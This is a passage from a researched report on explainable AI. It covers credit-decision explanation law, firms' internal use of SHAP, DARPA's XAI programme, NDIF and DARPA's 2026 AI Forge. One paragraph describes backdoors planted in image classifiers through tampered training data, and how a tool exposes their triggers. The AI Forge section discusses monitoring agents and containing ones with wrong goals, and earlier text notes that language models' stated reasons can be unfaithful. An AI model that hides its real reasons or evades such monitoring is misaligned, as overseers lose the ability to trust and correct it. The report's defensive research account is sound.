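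The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Bureau said lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too opaque for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders therefore could not lawfully use a model for these decisions if they could not give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate they are.

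The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the trade association America's Credit Unions quotes the Bureau as saying that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. The law firm Venable points out in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state regulators, courts and private plaintiffs may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance. But federal enforcement is weaker. Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026) reports that the Bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

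The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report. This includes employers, landlords and insurers (CFPB circular, Federal Register, 2024).

### What the bank must tell the applicant

Suppose the lender's neural network automatically refuses the applicant from the earlier example. SHAP gave +5 for her income and −15 for her debt, and the nearest counterfactual changed only her debt. The table shows how well four possible answers would probably satisfy each set of rules. The case is invented, and a court might judge the answers differently.

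| What the lender sends | GDPR | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| The network's parameters | Not enough, because she could not understand them | Not enough, because they state no reasons |
| A general description of the scoring procedure | Not enough, because it does not explain her result | Not enough, because it gives no reason specific to her |
| The SHAP values | Doubtful unless the lender explains what they mean | Enough if the letter names the factors that counted most against her |
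| The counterfactual | Possibly enough, since the Court suggested something similar | Enough only if it identifies the principal reasons |

The SHAP values would show the applicant which data the network used, as the Court requires, but she could easily mistake them for the effect of changing each fact. The counterfactual avoids this problem but leaves out her income, which the network also used. The safest European letter would therefore list both facts, explain briefly how the network used them and add the counterfactual, whereas an American lender could give just "level of debt" as the reason.

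Even that short answer depends on how the lender selects its reasons. The commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods, including comparing her with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The choice of comparison affects the answer, as the choice of baseline does in SHAP, so two lenders with the same network could give her different reasons and both comply.

Both sets of rules require the real reasons, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation would violate either one. Applicants would have trouble detecting such an explanation. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the score she received contradicted the refusal. European data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a firm, so they could test an explanation against the model. But the GDPR doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful, and attribution methods often disagree,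 so lenders have some room to choose a convenient explanation.

### The policy gaps of 2023

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) examined how governments approached explainability before most of these changes. It compared strategies, reports, laws and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, from 2018 onwards, with research on explanations. Many of the documents called for explainability without specifying the kind of explanation, its purpose or who should receive it. Governments mostly treated explanations as a way to manage risk and gave less attention to the people affected by decisions.

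The most detailed guidance came from the UK, where in 2020 the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published separate, non-binding advice for compliance staff, technical teams and managers. In the US, the standards agency NIST published research on what makes a good explanation in 2021, but little of it appeared in the agency's risk management framework two years later. Nannini and colleagues also warned that rules that let firms choose their explanations would allow them to pick the easiest or most flattering ones.

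Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Nannini and colleagues presented their work at a conference in June 2023, when the governments' draft of the AI Act contained no individual right to explanation. The European Parliament voted to add one on 14 June, during the conference, and it became Article 86. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment later clarified the GDPR's vague wording, and ISO and IEC published their specification on explainability in September 2025.

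Two other proposals that they had seen as a possible legal baseline failed. The European Commission withdrew its planned directive on AI liability in 2025, and the US Congress never passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British firms now have more freedom to make fully automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, as long as they inform people and let them contest the result.

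## What do banks, hospitals and other deploying firms use explanations for?

Laws on explanation are mainly meant to help people like the refused applicant, but firms give most of their explanations to their own staff. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the first study of how organisations use these methods, found this through interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations.

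About 20 of them were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain cases, and hoped explanations would help. Some also wanted a warning when new data drifted from the training data, evidence for internal audits, or reasons to give customers.

The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used explanations in practice. Engineers were the most common audience, and they mainly used explanations to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None of the explanations went to the person the model had evaluated.

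### Three early cases

One firm in the study helped banks explain their credit models. A bank's data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Risk analysts then used Shapley values to check that the model relied on the same features a person would. Loan officers could also see the values, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions, but the firm had not yet shown the values to applicants.

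The firm converted the values into percentages. An applicant with +5 for income and −15 for debt would learn that debt made up 75% of the decision. If the lender compared her with its typical successful applicant instead, the values would be −5 for income and −25 for debt, and debt would make up 83%. She could not work out from either percentage how much debt she would have to repay to be approved.

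The analysts' check also tests whether explanations are plausible rather than whether they are faithful to the model. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the correct answer, and this firm distrusted LIME because its explanations did not match people's intuitions.

A second firm, which analysed video of drivers' faces, did find a fault. It had trained a smile detector and a raised-cheek detector on the same videos. Heat maps showed that the cheek detector was using the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers could study only one video at a time. They had 100 million frames, and averaging the heat maps over many videos produced nothing meaningful.

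The third, an insurer, did want to explain its prices to customers, and planned to use influence functions to show each driver which past drivers had most affected her premium. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who affected everyone's premium even though they were unlike the other drivers.

### Evidence since 2019

Recent studies suggest that firms still use explanations mostly internally. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*, about the systems that recommend articles. None of the organisations explicitly reported using an explanation algorithm. Engineers usually looked for faults by hand, for instance by checking the recommendations for a few chosen users.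 Three organisations had dashboards that helped editors see what the system was doing.

One product manager thought the engineers "probably use everything", so some individual use may have gone unreported. A bad news recommendation also does little harm to any one reader, so these organisations have less reason than a bank to provide explanations. In a more general survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents wanted explanations for debugging and only 9% for regulatory compliance.

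Official figures show much wider use in finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, of which 75% were using AI. Among those users:

| Practice | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Any explanation method | 81% |
| Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs | 72% |
| Shapley values | 64% |
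| Three or more methods | More than half |

These figures are compatible with what Bhatt and colleagues found, because they may include firms that explain only some of their models, and they do not show who reads the explanations. Shapley values are so popular partly because Tree SHAP can quickly explain boosted trees, which made up 32% of all reported uses, more than any other type of model.

Explanations are rarely a financial firm's first priority. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, from developers and executives to regulators. The interviewees regarded accuracy and compliance as basic requirements that transparency could not replace. Speed and cost then determined what was feasible. Staff were more likely to adopt a tool if they could easily understand its output, which also helped them defend its decisions.

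EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, in which 63% said they would consider a less transparent AI system if it performed better. They might not actually buy one, and the survey's sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, both sell AI to banks. Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models.

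### The software that set the standard

Free software made some of these methods routine. The SHAP library, which Lundberg started, lets a data scientist compute and plot Shapley values in a few lines of code. In 2019, three large companies released broader collections. Microsoft's InterpretML combined its readable additive models with LIME and SHAP. Facebook, now Meta, released Captum, which offers integrated gradients and related methods for neural networks. IBM's AI Explainability 360 had the widest range, with feature attributions, rules, typical examples and contrastive explanations. Amazon and Google then added Shapley values to their cloud services, so customers could get them without installing anything.

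Feature attribution became the standard, even though the collections offered many other methods. All the industry experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* used methods such as LIME and SHAP. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a tool for non-programmers that offers SHAP and two other methods. One ranks features by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled, and the other charts how the average output changes with one feature. None of the three finds the most similar case that would have been approved when an applicant is refused, or traces a score to faulty training records.

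*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) helps show what this leaves out. The researchers matched questions that users might ask about a system to methods that could answer them. They then used this question bank in interviews with 20 designers at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. The table applies the question bank's nine categories to the refused loan.

| Category | Question about the loan | What could answer it |
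|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score applicants in general? | A ranking of features, or a simple tree or set of rules that imitates the model |
| Why | Why did she score 40? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't she score 55? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What would she score with average debt? | A chart of the score against debt |
| How to be that | What would get her to 55? | A counterfactual |
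| How to still be this | Which changes would leave the refusal in place? | A rule that covers her case |
| Input, output and performance | What data did the model learn from, what does the score mean, and how often is it wrong? | A description of the model |

Feature attribution for a single case answers only the "why" question. The last row covers three of the nine categories, and answering those requires good records rather than an explanation algorithm. The designers also reported that needs varied between users, and that the algorithms' explanations differed from the ones people give each other. Liao and colleagues spoke to designers at one company, not to users, so the question bank is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how often people ask each question.

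An explanation tool can be easy to run but produce output that is hard to use. In a small test reported in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), only two participants found a planted fault using SHAP, and only one did using LIME.

### What medicine asks for

Healthcare organisations were also among the early users. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study used counterfactuals to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and to suggest corrections. Applicants can act on such an explanation immediately, and anyone can check it against the form. The organisation's engineers also compared models by their average distance to the nearest counterfactual, because a larger distance meant small changes in the data were less likely to alter the result.

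Medical device regulators mainly demand evidence that the product works. In joint principles published in 2024, American, British and Canadian regulators asked makers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic "when available". A maker can therefore sell an opaque model if it can show that the model is safe and effective.

American law gives some makers of medical software a stronger reason to explain its recommendations. Since 2016, the law has exempted certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and doctors must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The exemption assumes that doctors will notice bad advice if they can see the reasons for it. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because heat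 maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, although it used X-rays, which the exemption doesn't cover.

### Why firms keep explanations to themselves

A firm that finds a fault in its model benefits directly, because it makes fewer bad loans or loses fewer customers. When it explains a refusal, most of the benefit goes to the applicant, while the firm pays for the explanation and for handling any complaint. This difference probably accounts for much of the pattern in the interviews.

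One of the staff Kareem and colleagues interviewed summed up newsrooms' fear of complaints from readers as "don't poke the bear". Another said that explanations would not set the product apart from its competitors, and worried that giving readers more control would make it harder to promote stories the editors considered important. Some doubted that there was any demand for explanations. One organisation had heard from only one person, a student, in its recommender's first year. But readers may not know there is anything to ask about, so the lack of questions is weak evidence that they don't care.

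Speed is a more practical obstacle. Suppose a fraud model takes a thousandth of a second to check a card payment. Explaining its decision by running it on 5,000 variants of the payment, one after another, would take five seconds, which is too long for a customer waiting at a till but fine for an engineer investigating last week's errors.

Explanations can also reveal the model. Suppose the lender still used its four-parameter formula and published Shapley values for z with every decision. If the average applicant has 0.5 late payments, the Shapley value for late payments is +0.4 for someone with one and +1.2 for someone with two. The difference, 0.8, is the lender's weight on a late payment. A rival could work out all three weights by submitting two applications that differed in all three facts, then use z from either application to find the remaining parameter.

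Without explanations, a rival would need four exact scores to copy the lender's formula, rather than two. For a formula with 100 features, it would need 101 scores without explanations but still only two with them. A neural network is much harder to copy, but explanations still help. Lenders can reduce the risk by giving reasons without numbers, which is all that American law requires.

Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations also feared model inversion, a privacy attack that uses a model's outputs to reconstruct personal data from its training set. Explanations by example can disclose such data directly. If the insurer had managed to show each driver the most influential past drivers, it would have had to hide the past drivers' identities.

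The standard explanations may not suit customers. Experts who assessed them against the GDPR for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found SHAP plots confusing, and some thought they could be misleading. But one expert pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further. That is a reason to send customers a short list of factors even when they would not understand a full explanation.

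### When the firm rents the model

A firm can act on these incentives only if it can examine the model it uses. In a 2024 survey, British financial firms reported that a third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models.

A newer edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which about 100 firms completed, suggests that this dependence is now substantial. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

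Now suppose the lender rents a language model to read applicants' files and draft decisions. The lender sends text to the supplier and gets only text back. It can't compute gradients, so it can't use integrated gradients or influence functions, and without activations it can't use probes, patching or sparse autoencoders. LIME and sampled Shapley values still work in principle, because they need only outputs. But explaining one decision by running 1,000 variants of a 20,000-token file would mean paying for 20 million tokens.

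The lender can more easily test a particular suspicion, such as whether surnames affect refusals, by changing the surname and running the model again. One pair of runs is weak evidence, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the model refused 30% of files with one surname and 35% with another, the lender would need about 1,400 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it would show that surnames affect refusals but not why, and the lender would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

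Asking the model for its reasons would be far cheaper, but a fluent answer may leave out what changed the decision, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. A lender that keeps its own scoring model and uses a language model only to put SHAP values into plain words faces a related risk. Evite and colleagues note that financial firms are experimenting with this and warn that the text can be plausible without being faithful. The lender can at least check each sentence against the SHAP values, though those values may also mislead.

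The lender could regain access to the internals by downloading a model with public weights. It could then train probes or trace how the model produced an answer, if it had people who knew how. Many firms don't have such people, and one of the news organisations had a data science team of four, all generalists.

Firms that keep renting AI depend heavily on what they can get into the contract. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised in February, participants complained that negotiations were slow because AI suppliers did not always know which rules regulated firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards. A single bank may have little power to demand more information, and some participants expected switching suppliers to become harder as firms build AI agents into their core processes.

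## What have governments paid for, and what did they get?

Firms mostly pay for explanations that help their own staff, but governments can fund research that no firm has a reason to buy. The best-documented example is the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. It ran from May 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help people who work with AI decide when to rely on it. Newer American programmes focus more on auditing and controlling capable systems.

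### What DARPA asked for

On 10 August 2016, DARPA published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals for machine learning methods that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The call gives two examples of such people. An intelligence analyst needs to know why a system has recommended certain activity for investigation. An operator testing an autonomous vehicle needs to know why it acts as it does so that they can decide how to use it on future missions. Both resemble the loan officer more than the refused applicant, because they can ignore the system's advice or stop using it.

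The call assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, an assumption that Rudin and other academics have since attacked. It suggested three strategies for getting both accuracy and explanations:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can recognise. It can also mean training a second network to put reasons into words, for example that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown.
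- **Interpretable models** are alternatives to neural networks with a structure that people can read, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect.
- **Model induction** treats a finished model as a black box, experiments with its inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Model induction is the only approach that is always post hoc, but others can be, such as using a second network to write reasons for the first network's outputs. That method has the weakness Lipton described, because the second network's training may reward reasons that sound right regardless of what the first network computed.

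DARPA chose two kinds of test problem to match two military uses. In data analytics, a system sorts through images, video and text, and an analyst decides which of its findings to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to control something like a simulated drone, and an operator reviews its behaviour and decides which tasks to give it next.

The next day, the programme's manager set out the terms in a briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). Gunning expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The budget fits that estimate. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) records $17.4 million for the 2018 financial year and $18.8 million for 2019, and requests $26.1 million for 2020.

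### Eleven teams and a psychology team

DARPA funded 11 development teams. Five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. The table draws on Gunning's 2017 progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and on a fuller 2019 account by Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

| Lead organisation | How the team tried to explain the system | Test problems |
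|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Extra networks that state or display reasons | Driving, a strategy game, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | A causal model inferred by experimenting on the network | Detecting pedestrians, an Atari game |
| UCLA | Diagrams that break a scene or task into parts | Robots in virtual reality, networks of video cameras |
| Oregon State | Programs that leave certain choices to a network, with labels for what the network responds to | Strategy games |
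| PARC | A model of human thinking that sits between the network and the user | Simulated drone flights |
| Carnegie Mellon | Descriptions of what a system has learned by trial and error, and the training data responsible | Games, service robots, teaching software |
| SRI International | The parts of an image or film that support an answer | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons labelled with concepts, plus similar cases and reasons against other answers | Questions about images |
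| UT Dallas | Probability models with a readable logical structure | Recognising activities such as cooking |
| Texas A&M | A simple model that imitates a deep one | Social media and news |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach the user how the model decides | Images and text |

A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation work for a person. DARPA wanted it to produce a computational model to predict which explanations would be effective. In March 2019 DARPA still planned to refine a computational model, but the model Gunning and Aha described that year was a diagram of steps. In the diagram, an explanation changes the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should improve the user's performance, and with experience the user should learn when to trust the system.

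Researchers can measure each step by asking users whether they are satisfied, testing whether they can predict what the system will do, scoring their performance on the task, and checking whether they rely on the system at the right times. DARPA wanted all of these measures because satisfaction alone is a weak indicator of performance. Gunning's briefing also offered "extra credit" for explanations that help users find and correct the system's errors.

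The US Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. Its template for experiments had four conditions:

1. The explainable system with its explanations switched off.
2. The same system with explanations.
3. The same system with only part of each explanation.
4. An ordinary, state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

The fourth condition matters because making a system explainable might reduce its accuracy. In an invented example, a loan officer makes the right decision in 85% of cases with an ordinary network, 82% with an explainable one that has its explanations switched off, and 86% when they are on. Comparing the first two conditions in the list would show a gain of four percentage points from the explanations, but a lender that replaced its ordinary network would gain only one. Many experiments on explanations by other researchers leave out the comparison with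 an ordinary network.

In the 18-month first phase, the teams picked their own test problems and ran their own experiments. Gunning had planned for the evaluator to set common problems in the second phase, so that the teams' systems could compete directly. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would choose the problems together.

### What the user studies found

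DARPA's Matt Turek summarised the results in a July 2021 briefing, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. He reported that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, a large number for a field in which Suh and colleagues found user studies in fewer than 1% of papers. But around 10,800 of them did an experiment without supervision, for instance on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most of these people were not the analysts and operators DARPA had set out to help.

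Turek's main findings were:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice increases their trust much more than explanations alone.

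Two of these agree well with research outside the programme. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted routes helped people mainly when the mazes were difficult. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that extra numbers had overloaded the people who failed to notice the unusual apartment.

Two experiments make it hard to accept the finding in Turek's summary that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. In the apartment experiment, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its error. On two of the three tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, and it cites a May 2019 report on the first phase, so it is unclear how much the later evaluations contributed. The finding may hold for only some kinds of explanation, so it isn't safe to apply it to a lender's SHAP values.

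The findings about preference and trust are also weaker than they look. DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately, and people can like or trust a system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Turek also presents results from individual teams, which succeeded in different ways. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom uses explanations to correct the model, without needing a user to understand them. It checks whether the parts of an image that led to a prediction match the evidence the model learned to associate with that class in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft.

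The Rutgers team and GE Healthcare built a system that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in chest X-rays. It explains its reading of an X-ray by showing similar ones from its training data, some with the condition and some without. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. This suggests that the examples conveyed how the algorithm behaves, including when it is wrong. The result does not show whether the system would help radiologists make better diagnoses.

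Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool that helps people find backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker who can tamper with a classifier's training data can plant a backdoor, which causes a mistake whenever a particular trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in an image. The tool alters images to fool the classifier, and in a classifier with a backdoor, these alterations tend to resemble the trigger. The user can cut out a suspicious patch or copy its colour, add it to other images, and see whether the classifier fails again. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the available automated detectors. The team also found that an approximate trigger was enough to set off a backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

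### Why one team changed its approach

The most informative account of what went wrong comes from Oregon State University. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of studies in which each disappointing result led to a new design.

The researchers began with 124 people and a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which showed where the AI was focusing. A third saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each option, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the AI's choice before they saw it. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

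Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars were more useful than the maps for predicting its next move. But success varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group. The study found no evidence that people's predictions improved with practice, as they should have if people were learning how the AI made its decisions.

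Dodge and colleagues wondered whether the AI was part of the problem. It had learned which actions worked well without learning a model of the game, so there may have been nothing coherent for users to understand. They built another AI, for a more complex game based on StarCraft II, that predicted the results of possible moves and searched through them before acting. Its explanation was the search tree, which was completely faithful but far too large to show in full.

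One team compared a new AI design, which looked ahead and showed people its search tree, with an AI that did not look ahead. They tested each with 11 people. People who saw the search tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation and reported 9 apparent flaws, compared with 20 remarks and 4 flaws in the other group. The groups were small, and more remarks do not necessarily mean better understanding, but the team kept the new design.

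The researchers then noticed that people were spending much of their effort working out how to assess an AI, so they adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army has used since the 1970s to learn from exercises. For each decision, the user first writes down what should happen, watches what does happen, looks at the explanation, says why it happened, and records what they have learned.

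In a final experiment, all participants had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who followed it found significantly more of the AI's real flaws, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. The participants knew this type of game well but had no background in AI, which makes them closer to DARPA's intended users than a random online sample would be.

Part of the benefit may come from having to commit to a prediction first. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to write down their own price estimate before seeing the model's, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's error. A lender could try this cheaply by having loan officers record a view of each application before seeing the score. Most of DARPA's teams had set out to build better explanation algorithms, but neither result required one.

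### Did DARPA invent post hoc explanation?

Some of the field's standard methods predate DARPA's research programme, though people sometimes credit DARPA with creating them. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, and DARPA's call of August 2016 already cites it as an example of model induction. The programme's research began nine months after the call. LIME also had predecessors, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite work from 2010 on gradients as explanations and on attributions from game theory, the idea behind SHAP.

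DARPA helped fund LIME in a small and indirect way, though not through XAI. The LIME paper acknowledges support from the US Office of Naval Research and from TerraSwarm, a research centre that belonged to a programme DARPA sponsored jointly with the semiconductor industry.

Some teams also brought existing methods. Raytheon's team used GradCAM, the heat-map method that passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Two of the team's members had helped develop it before the programme started. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" also predates the programme, going back to at least 2004, when researchers used it for a military training simulation.

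DARPA added money, a memorable name and an insistence on testing explanations with people. It also promised, on the programme's original web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that the final delivery would be a library of tools that others could develop further for military or commercial use. Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley team, published a collection called XAITK, but firms have mostly settled on LIME and SHAP, which came from outside the programme.

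### Other governments, other purposes

European funding has addressed the refused applicant's concerns more closely. In 2019 the European Research Council, which funds academic science, gave the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti about €2.5 million for a five-year project also called XAI. One of its aims was to combine many local explanations of a black box into a simple global one. It also included legal and ethical work on the GDPR. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme paid for NL4XAI, a network that trained 11 doctoral researchers in explaining AI systems in ordinary language.

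In 2022 the National Natural Science Foundation of China opened a major research plan on explainable and general-purpose AI methods. The plan treats explanation as a basic science problem, alongside the theory of why deep learning works and the use of AI in scientific research.

Britain has focused more on the most capable models. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That July, the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. Interpretability is one of the fields the fund supports.

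### Paying for access

University researchers have difficulty running large models in a way that lets them study the internals. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and ten high-end graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can't hold it. Commercial services run such models cheaply but don't usually give access to the activations.

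The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build a shared solution, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF described the access NDIF would give as "a capability currently unavailable in academia". The award record, HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, dates the project from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6.2 million of this.

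NDIF keeps large open models running on a supercomputing cluster in Illinois. Researchers write code that specifies which activations to read or replace, send it to the cluster, and get the results back. Someone with a laptop could repeat the Dallas and Oakland patching experiment on a model that their university could not afford to run. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, which keeps the cost down. The grant also pays for a software library that runs the same experiments on smaller computers, and for training across the country with help from a network of 63 universities and colleges.

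The service now works, and NDIF's *The Fabric* offers free remote access to it, although NSF's 2026 *NAIRR at 2 years* still describes what researchers "will be able to" do with it. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed models including Llama-3.1-405B, an image generator and a small model from OpenAI. Users can also load other models, including versions saved partway through training.

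NSF hasn't published an evaluation of NDIF. One would look very different from DARPA's, because NDIF doesn't produce explanations itself and its success depends on what other people discover with it. NDIF can't help anyone study the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose parameters are secret. Llama-3.1-405B came out in July 2024, so findings about it may not carry over to the models that governments now worry about most.

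### From trust to oversight

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 put interpretability back on DARPA's agenda. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability among the plan's research priorities. Under the plan, DARPA is to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping systems within the limits their operators set) and resistance to attack, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models.

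In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June it opened a programme called AI Forge with a report on the research it wanted. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending on the grounds that these research problems have no immediate commercial payoff. The programme offers university teams access to computing and models on the scale that leading companies use, which could fill the gap that NDIF leaves.

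Its aims for interpretability differ noticeably from those of 2016:

| | XAI (2016 call and briefing) | AI Forge (June 2026 report) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an explanation | An analyst or operator who depends on the system | Operators, and anyone who has to audit the system or assign responsibility |
| Typical question | Why did you do that, and when can I trust you? | Why did the system take this sequence of actions? |
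| What a good explanation does | Improves the user's understanding, performance and trust | Identifies the cause of a behaviour and predicts what the system will do under stress |
| Main danger | People can't tell when to rely on the system | The system fails after many steps, or a fluent but false explanation makes people trust it too much |

The report dismisses explanations of the form "this feature mattered" as correlational. It calls on researchers to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and then to extend this work to agents that set goals, make plans, use tools and update their own memory. When a monitor detects an agent doing something unintended, interpretability tools should suggest testable hypotheses about why. A separate problem is how investigators without access to a model's internals, such as those at a lender that rents its language model, can find the cause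 of failures that build up over a long series of interactions.

The section on control goes further and recommends containing agents in case they are untrustworthy, either because they have learned the wrong goals or because they behave unpredictably on long tasks. DARPA's 2016 call, by contrast, described AI systems as "partners" and focused mainly on the risk that people would be unable to understand them.

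DARPA's goals have only partly changed. It still wants tools that its operators can use, and still asks researchers to tailor explanations to particular roles. Security was already a concern in the earlier work, as Carnegie Mellon's research on backdoors shows. But in 2016 DARPA hoped that explanations would help people make better decisions. By 2026 it wanted much of the explaining and checking to be automatic, because agents can act faster than people can supervise them.

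DARPA also looked for applicants in a new place, LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted there, invited universities to describe what they could contribute. According to NSF, a non-profit organisation would run the forum that connects universities, companies and agencies. Griffin (2026) puts the funding at $750,000 to $3 million per project in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a blog post for grant applicants.

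DARPA plans to revise the research agenda every six months, and a second version is out. The forum's website, hosted by GovSignals, now lists two interpretability problems instead of the original five. They are predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise has moved to a new area called assurance. The federal evaluation body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

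The site, where the next schedule is due on 23 October, lists research questions and instructions for applicants but no awards, so AI Forge had no results to evaluate at that point. Its report calls for rigorous benchmarks based on real missions. DARPA similarly planned common test problems for all 11 XAI teams, but Turek's summary presents their results separately, on different tasks, and does not show which of the three strategies worked best.

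## What do university researchers work on?

Universities led seven of the eleven development teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme, but the agency set the goals. When academics choose their own topics, most propose new methods of explanation. They disagree about whether the field needs more methods, better foundations or a different aim.

### A count of 617 papers

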